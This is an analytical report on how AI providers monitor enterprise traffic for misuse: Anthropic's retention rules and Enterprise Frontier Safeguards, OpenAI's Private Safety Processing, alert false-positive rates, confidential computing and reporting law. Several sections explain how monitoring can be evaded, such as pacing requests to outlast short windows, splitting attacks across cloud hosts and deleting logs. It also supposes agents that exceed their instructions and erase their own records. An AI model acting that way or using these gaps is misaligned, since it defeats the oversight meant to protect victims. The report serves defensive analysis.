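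The two companies disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI also argued that checking each interaction separately would miss serious risks. Its remedy was Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff, but it had only begun to test this system. OpenAI had therefore promised to keep ZDR before PSP was widely available. In the meantime, its ZDR customers had only the per-request checks that OpenAI had just described as insufficient for some risks.

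### The temporary return of ZDR

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprises hold the retained data in their own cloud accounts. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the mandatory copy would still exist. The plan might satisfy a bank that objects to Anthropic holding the data, but it would not satisfy a law firm that wants no copy to exist.

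On 1 September Anthropic announced this plan as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its system for automatically monitoring records in the customer's own storage. EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic said eligible customers would have ZDR on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 until it was. Stripe, which had endorsed the June rule, now praised the prospect of keeping conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

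As of December, Anthropic still requires at least 30 days' retention by default for all six Covered Models. ZDR is a temporary exception for Fable, which now includes the 5.2 version released in November, and Anthropic's description of the offer doesn't include Mythos. Customers using EFS would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, according to The Stack, a technology news site. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) fairly describes Anthropic as backing away from the requirement under pressure from enterprises, but its headline overstates the change.

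To qualify for the exception, a customer has to use the model for its own internal business applications. Anthropic or the cloud host contacts customers it considers eligible, though others can ask to be considered. Some application vendors may pass the option on to their own clients under terms agreed with Anthropic, so a bank that buys its patching agent from a vendor may not have ZDR even if it would qualify directly. Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement at any time, including in response to misuse. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement continue under ZDR.

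These conditions limit the risk, because an attacker would find it much harder to pass as an established bank's internal application than to open an ordinary account. But in arguing for retention, Anthropic itself cited thieves who use enterprise customers' credentials, and if a thief steals a key from a customer with ZDR, the customer's ZDR covers the thief too. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the cross-request content monitoring that it called essential in August. It may have judged the risk small for well-known companies over a few months. It is equally plausible that Anthropic yielded to the commercial pressure it had predicted, and both may be true.

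The alternative, EFS, has since become available. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described EFS as in public beta. Anthropic calls the ZDR offer a transition to EFS, so a bank that relies on that offer should expect it to end.

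### Where the retained data sits

For customers without an exception, the company that holds the 30-day copy depends on how they reach the model.

| Route to a Covered Model | Who holds the copy | How the customer turns on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | For each workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | For each workspace |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | For each account and Region, or each project |
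| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not specified by Anthropic | For each Azure subscription |
| Claude Enterprise chat and Cowork | Anthropic | Already on |

Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock are easy to confuse because both names refer to Amazon and a bank could buy either through its existing Amazon account. Anthropic handles the data retained on Claude Platform on AWS under the same controls as on its own API, while data retained on Bedrock stays with AWS. On Foundry, a company whose Azure subscription has zero data retention needs to create a separate subscription for the Covered Models.

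Amazon's statements in June suggest that the Bedrock entry would have been different then. In its launch post for Fable 5, AWS warned customers that once they opted into retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The AWS documentation from that month was consistent with the post and described the sharing setting that InfoQ reported on.

Securosis, a security research firm, objected that this removed the main reason for using Bedrock. Many companies had bought Claude through Amazon because Anthropic couldn't see their data there. Securosis argued that without that separation, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

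Yet Anthropic told Bedrock customers on its June help page that retained data would stay in their AWS environment. So in the same week, the two companies gave the same customers incompatible answers about who would hold their prompts.

Amazon's current documentation shows that, as of December, the content stays within AWS and Amazon's staff do any human review, even for customers who still have the old sharing setting. The change had happened by the launch of Fable 5.1, because HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement, already describes review by Amazon within its own boundary.

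The June warning is therefore out of date, though AWS hasn't corrected the launch post, which shows no update after 10 June. It's unclear from the current wording whether Anthropic received any Bedrock customer's prompts during the summer, so a bank that used Fable 5 on Bedrock in June or July would have to ask Amazon. The bank might also check where Amazon stored the data. If it lets Bedrock send requests to other Regions when one is busy, Amazon keeps the retained copy in the Region that processed the request, which could be a problem if the bank has promised clients to keep their data in one country.

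### Does retention push customers to open models?

Critics of strict retention can argue that it could reduce the monitoring it is meant to support, because a company that can't accept the rule may run an open-weight model privately, where no provider monitors it. This is possible, and the size of the effect can be roughly estimated.

Let *a* be the share of attacks that the provider catches under ZDR, *b* the larger share it catches with retention, and *f* the share of customers who leave for a model that no provider monitors. If the customers who leave are as likely to be involved in attacks as those who stay, the provider catches *b*(1 − *f*) of all attacks with retention. This is more than it catches under ZDR only if *f* is less than 1 − *a*/*b*.

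Isak and Dressman's detector raised the share of attacks caught from 44.6% to 75% when it could use a user's earlier sessions. At those rates, retention would be worth having unless more than about 40% of customers left. The gain in the cross-account experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues was smaller, from 55% to 65.8%, which lowers the threshold to about 16% of customers.

Both experiments concentrated on attacks that someone had divided or repeated. Suppose that only one attack in ten is of that kind, and that real-time checks catch 95% of the others with or without retention. Using Isak and Dressman's figures for the divided attacks, the provider would catch about 90% of all attacks under ZDR and 93% with retention. Then the departure of a little over 3% of customers would cancel the gain. The argument thus depends heavily on the unknown share of misuse that is divided. (The calculation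 also counts all attacks equally. If the divided ones are the most dangerous, as Anthropic believes, retention would be worth a larger loss of customers.)

But most customers who object to retention have easier options than running a model themselves. They can keep using older Claude models under ZDR, which Anthropic invites eligible customers to do, or switch to OpenAI. Either way, a provider runs real-time classifiers on their traffic, so monitoring is no worse than if Anthropic had kept ZDR for everyone. Only customers who leave hosted models altogether count towards *f*.

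A provider has to approve a company before giving it ZDR, so the companies that a retention rule drives away are mostly established businesses, not criminals. The main risks from these companies are stolen keys and agents that misbehave. If the bank ran a model on its own servers, a thief could no longer use a stolen provider key to run attacks at the bank's expense, but an intruder in the bank's network could still misuse the model. The patching agent could also still exceed its instructions, and the bank would have to detect this without a provider's classifiers.

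There is little evidence that companies have replaced hosted models with open-weight ones because of the retention rule, and none of the accounts cited here names a company that did. Forlini reported that some companies were considering models they could run themselves. The Next Web mentions European startups that sell companies control over their AI, which suggests that some people expect demand. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, refers to a "relatively low adoption rate" for Fable 5 but doesn't attribute it to retention, and customers who avoided Fable may simply have stayed on Opus.

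They do support a weaker version of the argument, that strict retention can lose a provider customers for its newest model. Anthropic expected this and restored ZDR for some of them within three months, so the strict rule wasn't in force long enough for anyone to see how many would have switched to open models. Anthropic and the cloud hosts could find out more by asking the customers who declined Fable 5 in the summer what they used instead.

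## Can a provider monitor records that the customer holds?

A provider can run its detection software on records in the customer's own storage, instead of keeping prompts itself or deleting them at once. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) both work this way. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, describes the appeal for a bank: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." But the provider gives up control over the evidence and over who follows up on it, so the monitoring depends heavily on the customer.

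### How EFS works

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers. Many objected to adding another "trusted data vendor". They could avoid this by keeping the records with a cloud company they already used.

Pogorelec describes the version that entered public beta in November 2026. Suppose the bank's engineers wrote the patching agent themselves, the agent uses Claude Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic, and the bank has switched on every EFS option. A request then goes through these steps.

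1. The agent sends its request. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as usual, and the model answers.
2. The prompt and the response go to the bank's own cloud storage, for example Amazon S3. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. The bank's own key encrypts the records. The bank decides who may open them and logs each access.
4. Anthropic's monitoring software reads a rolling window of the records and looks for patterns across requests. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials among its targets. The software also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.
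5. If the software finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
6. The bank collects the Safety Case from its storage or through an API. It can feed the case into the system where its security team already gathers alerts from other tools.
7. The bank's staff look up the conversations and decide what happened.

Anthropic's Safety Cases are alerts, although in AI safety the term usually means a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Leaving out the text makes the alerts easier to circulate, since dozens of people may have access to a bank's alert system but few of them are cleared to read a client's legal correspondence. A case presumably identifies the sessions involved so that an analyst can find them.

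Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A customer that chose customer-owned storage without fully automated review would have the records in its own account, but Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to read flagged conversations. A client who hears that a supplier "uses EFS" should therefore ask which options the supplier has turned on. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of them, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

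With fully automated review, Anthropic's staff see no content, and Anthropic doesn't use the content to train models or classifiers. The flags go straight to the customer. When it announced EFS, Anthropic didn't say whether it also receives a copy of each Safety Case, or even a count of them. It would need at least the count to notice a customer with an unusual number.

### When Amazon or Google runs the safeguards

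On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud host rather than Anthropic operates the EFS safeguards, and the data never leaves the host's environment. Pogorelec reported in late November that support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

This suits a bank that already trusts Amazon with its customer records and doesn't want to have to trust Anthropic too. But "customer-controlled storage" means less here, because Amazon owns the machines that hold the records and runs the software that reads them. The bank relies on its keys, access logs and contract for protection against Amazon, as it does for everything else it stores there.

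Under this arrangement, Anthropic relies on Amazon to monitor Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic can set some requirements, such as human review of Fable traffic by AWS, but it can't examine the conversations to check how well Amazon meets them. If Amazon's detectors missed a kind of attack that Anthropic's would have caught, Anthropic might learn of it only from a victim.

In early November, AWS said that Bedrock customers eligible for EFS would have ZDR until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon would keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS said then that it planned to let customers use their own keys and storage, and the beta followed later that month. A bank that wants the records in its own account from January may not get this automatically. Amazon also approves ZDR separately for each account and model, so approval for Fable 5.1 may not cover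 Fable 5.2.

Google has a related arrangement for some of its own models. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, logs for abuse monitoring stay inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review. However, these logs aren't encrypted with the customer's own keys, so the customer can't cut off access by withdrawing a key, as it could under EFS.

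### How PSP differs

When OpenAI previewed PSP in August 2026, it planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. For customers with ZDR, the content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

The Next Web reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later conversation, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. PSP's software is supposed to connect the two conversations.

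PSP then sends the full alert to the customer and only the category of activity and its severity to OpenAI. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the content, even after a flag. A customer that appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

| | EFS (public beta, November 2026) | PSP (preview, August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's Amazon or Google storage | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage (in development) |
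| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it chooses that option | Customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
| Who runs the monitoring | Anthropic, or Amazon and Google on their own platforms | OpenAI |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff receive | No content; Anthropic did not specify whether they receive anything else | Category and severity |
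| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| Length of the window | "Rolling", with no stated length | Not stated |

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, includes a comparison made in August by Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It may have gone further, since OpenAI definitely receives a signal it can act on and Anthropic may not.

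Encryption protects less in these designs than the announcements might suggest. Ordinary monitoring software can't search encrypted text, so something has to decrypt the records first. OpenAI's staff may have no copy of the customer's key, but the monitoring software must be able to use it, at least briefly. The same is true of EFS. Cloud key services can log each use of a key, so the bank could see from the log that the software decrypted 3,000 records last night, but not where the decrypted text went. The bank could also withdraw the key.

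### Can the customer delete or withhold records?

A customer that controls its storage can normally delete what is in it. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers would keep the EFS records under their own retention policies. If the bank deletes logs after seven days and Anthropic sets no minimum retention period, the monitoring software cannot check anything older than a week.

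An honest bank has little reason to delete evidence that someone stole from it, but an intruder or a dishonest employee who can administer the storage might. The patching agent is also a risk because it has administrator permissions on the bank's servers. If its service account can also reach the records, a misbehaving agent could erase its own history. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account that no agent can access, and by using a write-once setting, which blocks deletion for a fixed period.

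A record is harder to withhold than to delete if it comes from the provider's side. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider knows how many requests it has answered and can compare that number with the number of records in storage. If the customer's software writes the records instead, it could omit or change some, and a count alone would not reveal the changes.

A provider could detect changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A common kind takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 10 million sessions of 100 requests each would need 32 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. If the provider mixed a secret key into the calculation, nobody without that key could test guesses about the text against the hash. In an appeal, the provider could also use the hashes to confirm that the conversation the bank sent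 was the one that took place. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned such a check when it announced its system.

Fingerprints don't prevent a customer from ignoring an alert. Under EFS, Anthropic says, the customer's "people take it from there". If they don't, the real-time classifiers still block individual requests, but nobody follows up on the pattern that EFS was built to find. The problem is worse if the person who receives the alert is the one misusing the model.

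### How far back, and across how many customers?

The longer the rolling window, the more slowly an attacker has to work to avoid detection. In the earlier arithmetic, an account reached even odds of being harmful only at its 28th suspicious request. If an attacker sends one such request a day and the monitor considers nothing else, a 30-day window holds enough requests to reach that point, while a seven-day window holds only seven.

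A running score for each account would get round a short window, but Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. The customer can then reasonably ask what the system stores, where and for how long, because a detailed enough score is itself a record of the customer's activity.

Linking patterns between customers is harder. The cross-account monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested gave one language model similar requests from different accounts. If each customer's records stay in a separate store under a separate key, no model can compare requests from different customers unless some text, or something derived from it, leaves the store. OpenAI says PSP should address coordination across accounts, and Anthropic says that data must be "correlated across time and accounts". Neither company said in its announcement whether that includes accounts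 belonging to different customers.

The software could make limited comparisons between customers. If it found a hidden malicious instruction in one bank's log files, it could take away a fingerprint of the instruction and look for a match at other companies. An exact fingerprint fails if the attacker changes a word. A looser fingerprint would also match similar text, but it would reveal more about what the customer's records contain.

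Cloud hosting divides the monitoring further. If a thief stole five companies' keys, two for Anthropic's own service, two for Bedrock and one for Google Cloud, three different companies would each see only part of the campaign. They could exchange alerts, but alerts with no content would give them little to compare. For attacks spread over many customers, EFS may therefore be appreciably weaker than the 30-day store of direct customers' traffic, which Anthropic can search as a whole.

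### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a provider's enterprise customers run 10 million sessions a month, and 10 of those sessions are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of the harmful sessions raises 9 true alerts. If it wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones, it also raises about 1,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

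One central team at the provider could handle this. At 20 minutes an alert, the work would take about 340 hours a month, or just over two full-time analysts. The analysts would see a real case every two or three working days, so they would learn to recognize one.

If a system sends each customer its own alerts, and the same alerts are spread evenly over 500 customers, each customer gets about two a month. The average customer receives a real one every four and a half years, after roughly 110 false ones. In any given year, about 80% of customers would see no real case. A reviewer may well have changed jobs before a real alert arrives, and one who has cleared every alert for three years will probably clear the next one too.

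The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. The table keeps detection at 90% throughout, although in practice a stricter monitor would miss more attacks.

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alerts a month | Alerts per customer a month | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 147,000 | 294 | 0.006% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.9% |
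| 0.001% | 100 | 0.2 | 8% |

The first row uses the rate at which Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor refused harmless conversations. A commercial system would need a rate about 150 times lower just to reach the third row. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only one true alert a month.

Real attacks would be less evenly spread. A thief with one bank's key might cause all nine true alerts, and that bank would then receive eleven alerts in a month instead of two. A security team that tracked the number of alerts could notice the increase and would have good reason to look harder. The other 499 customers would receive only false alarms.

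Customers are also better placed to clear false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. The bank's analyst can open the change ticket, see that the patching agent had approval to scan the network, and close the alert in two minutes. An analyst at Anthropic would have to write to the bank and wait. A central team is better placed to recognise the rare real attack, but in regulated industries it may not be allowed to read the conversations.

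The provider may also lose feedback for improving the monitor. When its own staff review flagged conversations, they learn which alerts were false. Under EFS, Anthropic's staff can't see the content and Anthropic doesn't train classifiers on it. Unless customers report which alerts were false, Anthropic may not know whether its false alarm rate is 0.01% or 0.1%.

### What can a provider do with a category and a severity?

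Suppose OpenAI receives the signal "cyber, high" about the bank's account. At the rates above, the alert has less than a 1% chance of being real. If OpenAI suspended every account on the first signal, it would interrupt about 110 innocent customers for each guilty one. The high severity rating should raise the chance that the alert is real, but OpenAI hasn't said by how much.

Two alerts on the same account can be much stronger evidence than one. Under these assumptions, a harmful session is 9,000 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alert, so a single alert raises the odds of harm from one in a million to about 1 to 111. A second, independent alert raises them to about 81 to 1. But false alarms on one account are rarely independent, since a harmless network scan that looks like an attack on Monday will probably look like one on Tuesday.

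Short of suspending the customer, the provider can ask for an explanation, make its classifiers stricter for that account, or block a single API key. Under Amazon's general procedure for Bedrock, when automated systems detect a possible violation, Amazon may request information by writing to the email address registered for the AWS account, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who has left, a bank could lose its agent without anyone having read the warning.

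Asking the customer works well enough when it is a known bank that wants to catch the thief as much as OpenAI does. But a customer that might itself be the attacker could invent a penetration test (an authorised practice attack) or share only the innocent half of the conversation. OpenAI would have to decide based on little more than the signal, the account's billing history and how plausible the customer's explanation is.

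A category also doesn't identify the victims. When Anthropic found the espionage campaign of September 2025, it could notify the affected organisations. A provider that knows only "cyber, high" can stop the account, but it can't tell a hospital that someone has been inside its network. Only the customer could do that, after finding the hospital's name in its own records. If the bank's key is stolen, customer-held records are still an improvement on plain ZDR. As long as the system records every request made with the key, the bank would have a record of the thief's requests, which it would otherwise lack.

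Gogia called PSP a privacy-preserving way of detecting abuse rather than a forensic record for the enterprise. In Gogia's view, ZDR moves forensic work to the customer without reducing it. A large bank has people who can do that work, but a ten-person software company probably doesn't.

### Who can check that nobody reads the content?

Both companies promise that their staff can't see what the monitoring software reads. The Next Web observed in August that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's promise before the white paper appeared. Gogia considered the architecture entirely feasible but thought verification was the hard part.

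A customer can run a limited test from outside by planting bait. It puts a fake password or key in a prompt and waits to see whether anyone tries to use it. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, describes a large experiment of this kind. Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts and caught three AI providers that had suffered breaches, and somebody tested stolen AWS keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that ZDR is "a promise, not a control". (McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so the conclusion suits the company's business.)

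Bait can prove that a leak has happened, but it can't rule one out. A thief who tries out stolen keys will set it off, but an employee who quietly reads a merger plan won't.

Access logs are more direct evidence. Anthropic offers eligible customers on its standard 30-day retention both customer-managed keys and logs of access to their data. Under EFS, the bank has logs from its own cloud account, which are better evidence because Anthropic doesn't produce them. But these logs record only that the monitoring software opened a file. To find out whether an Anthropic engineer could make that software copy the text elsewhere, someone has to examine the software and the rules for changing it.

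Outside assessors could do this. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their protocol includes a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. Assessors with that sort of access could read PSP's code and try to extract a customer's text from it. But their findings would apply only to the version they examined, and OpenAI could change the software soon afterwards.

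### Confidential computing

Confidential computing addresses the problem of changing software and could be used in monitoring. It relies on processors that protect a running program and its data from the people who operate the machine.

1. The processor encrypts the part of memory that the monitoring program uses, so that administrators and other software on the machine can't read it.
2. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of its code, known as a measurement.
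3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is called a remote attestation.
4. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version that the bank, or an auditor it trusts, has approved. If they match, it releases the key to the records.
5. The program reads the records and sends out an alert. If an engineer had changed one line of its code, the measurement would have been different and the program would never have received the key.

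The bank then no longer has to trust everyone at the provider who has an administrator's password, but it still has to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever reviewed the code. Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is harmless, so an approved program that emailed every prompt to a reviewer would still pass the check.

Auditors therefore need to look closely at what the program can send out, which is easier if each alert can contain very little. An alert with a paragraph of free text could contain a password. If an alert consists only of one of ten categories and one of five severities, it has 50 possible values and carries less than six bits. Even a malicious program could then leak less than one typed character of the bank's data per alert, unless it also used the timing of the alerts as a code.

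Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with such features, and the large cloud companies rent them out. Since 2024 Apple has used a similar design for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones, and it publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. But in October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from these protected areas with cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company running the data centre has.

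The technique is much less mature when used for safety monitoring. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, without making routine human access the default. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates, and calls the subject "an open area of exploration".

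A safety team wants to change its detectors within hours of learning about a new attack, but each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to approve. The customer's monitoring falls behind if it approves updates slowly, but the attestation protects it much less if it approves them automatically. Publishing the code, as Apple does, would make approval easier, but attackers could then test their prompts against the detectors in private. Anthropic didn't mention attestation when it announced EFS, nor did OpenAI when it previewed PSP, so customers can't assume that either system uses it.

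### Summaries instead of conversations

A provider can also study summaries of what customers do, without its staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this, in December 2024. A language model first notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out names and other private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations and arranges the rest in a hierarchy. An analyst might see a group titled "finding servers that run outdated software" and the number of conversations in it, but not the bank's list of servers.

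Clio can find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. The individual conversations didn't necessarily break any rule, and the coordination became visible only when Clio grouped them.

The minimum group size makes Clio much less suitable for detecting catastrophic misuse. It protects privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do, which may include a serious attack. If 10 sessions in 10 million were harmful, a system that hid every group of fewer than 100 conversations would either drop the attack or merge it with a larger group of legitimate security work. Lowering the minimum would reveal more attacks, but it would also expose more innocent customers with unusual projects.

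Anthropic has a more targeted variation, which C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* calls "hierarchical summarization". It combines summaries of individual interactions to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations. For example, a model might summarise each of the patching agent's 200 steps, then summarise the summaries, and flag the result if the whole job looked like an intrusion. This method needs no minimum group size, so it can reveal a single campaign, but a summary of one customer's work is nearly as sensitive as the work itself.

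Usage summaries are more mature than confidential monitoring, since Anthropic has used them on real traffic for about two years. They could also make a short retention window less of a problem. The bank could delete its prompts after seven days but keep a one-line summary of each session for a year, so the monitoring software could still connect a network scan in March with a stolen password in June. Unlike the checklist in Isak and Dressman's detector, the summary needn't be limited to attacks that experts had already listed. But it would omit most details, so an investigator in June could not recover the commands the agent ran in March.

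## What does the law require each party to watch for and report?

EFS and PSP are voluntary. None of the laws below requires a provider to store its customers' prompts or search them for patterns. They mostly require companies to report harm once they know about it, and put the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who has duties | What they must report | Deadline | In force? |
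|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general models | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks | 2 to 15 days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents and dangerous systems | Immediately, or without undue delay | No, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
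| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Nothing (it removes a defence in court) | None | Yes |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody (guidance for organisations that deploy agents) | Nothing | None | Published January 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | Major technology incidents | 24 hours at most for the first notice | Yes |

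### What the EU asks of providers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. The provider must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

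These duties began on 2 August 2025, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no grace period.

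Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) counts 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has refused to sign.

The code requires "appropriate" monitoring after a model goes on sale and lists eleven example methods, ranging from collecting user feedback to watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Only one involves logging the model's inputs and outputs, and it specifies techniques that preserve privacy. Signatories must take the examples into account but don't have to use them all, so offering zero data retention doesn't by itself breach the code.

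The code is stricter when the provider also supplies the agent. A signatory that provides or deploys an AI system built on its own model has to monitor the model as part of that system. This would cover Claude Code and Claude Managed Agents, but not the patching agent that the bank's engineers wrote. For the bank's agent, the code relies on more general monitoring. One method it suggests is monitoring things outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

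The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of the listed harms, according to the text in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The code sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm and adds cybersecurity breaches to the list.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
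| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurred. The provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

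The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and whatever material shows the model's part in the incident. An analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs, can come later. The provider updates the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It has to keep its documentation for at least five years. The Commission has published a reporting template. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

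A serious incident or near miss can also require the provider to reconsider its original justification for releasing the model. If the event materially undermines that justification, the provider must update the model's safety report and send the new version to the AI Office. A pattern of agents almost exceeding their permissions could therefore matter to the regulator before anyone was harmed, if the provider knew about it.

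### What the EU will ask of deployers

The AI Act's monitoring duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing.

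Suppose the bank buys an agent to score mortgage applicants. Article 26 would require it to do the following.

1. Follow the instructions for use and appoint competent people to oversee the agent.
2. Monitor how the agent works. (A bank can meet this duty by following the governance rules that already apply to financial firms.)
3. Stop using the agent if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.
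4. Report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier and then to the authorities.
5. Keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the bank controls them and other law allows.

Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the law requires so little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use. The supplier has to design ways for people to oversee the agent, such as a stop button, and may leave some of them for the deployer to set up. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to set them up.

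None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One stated reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

The delay may last longer for systems already in use. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the new date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The bank could start using its mortgage agent in November 2027 and owe none of the duties above until then. It's unclear whether replacing the agent's model with a newer one would count as a significant change, and providers release new models every few months. (For systems intended for public authorities, providers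 and deployers have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

Article 73 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it formally took effect in August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so Article 73 seems to have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

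### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require them to monitor customers' traffic or keep logs of it.

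A developer must report four kinds of event to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

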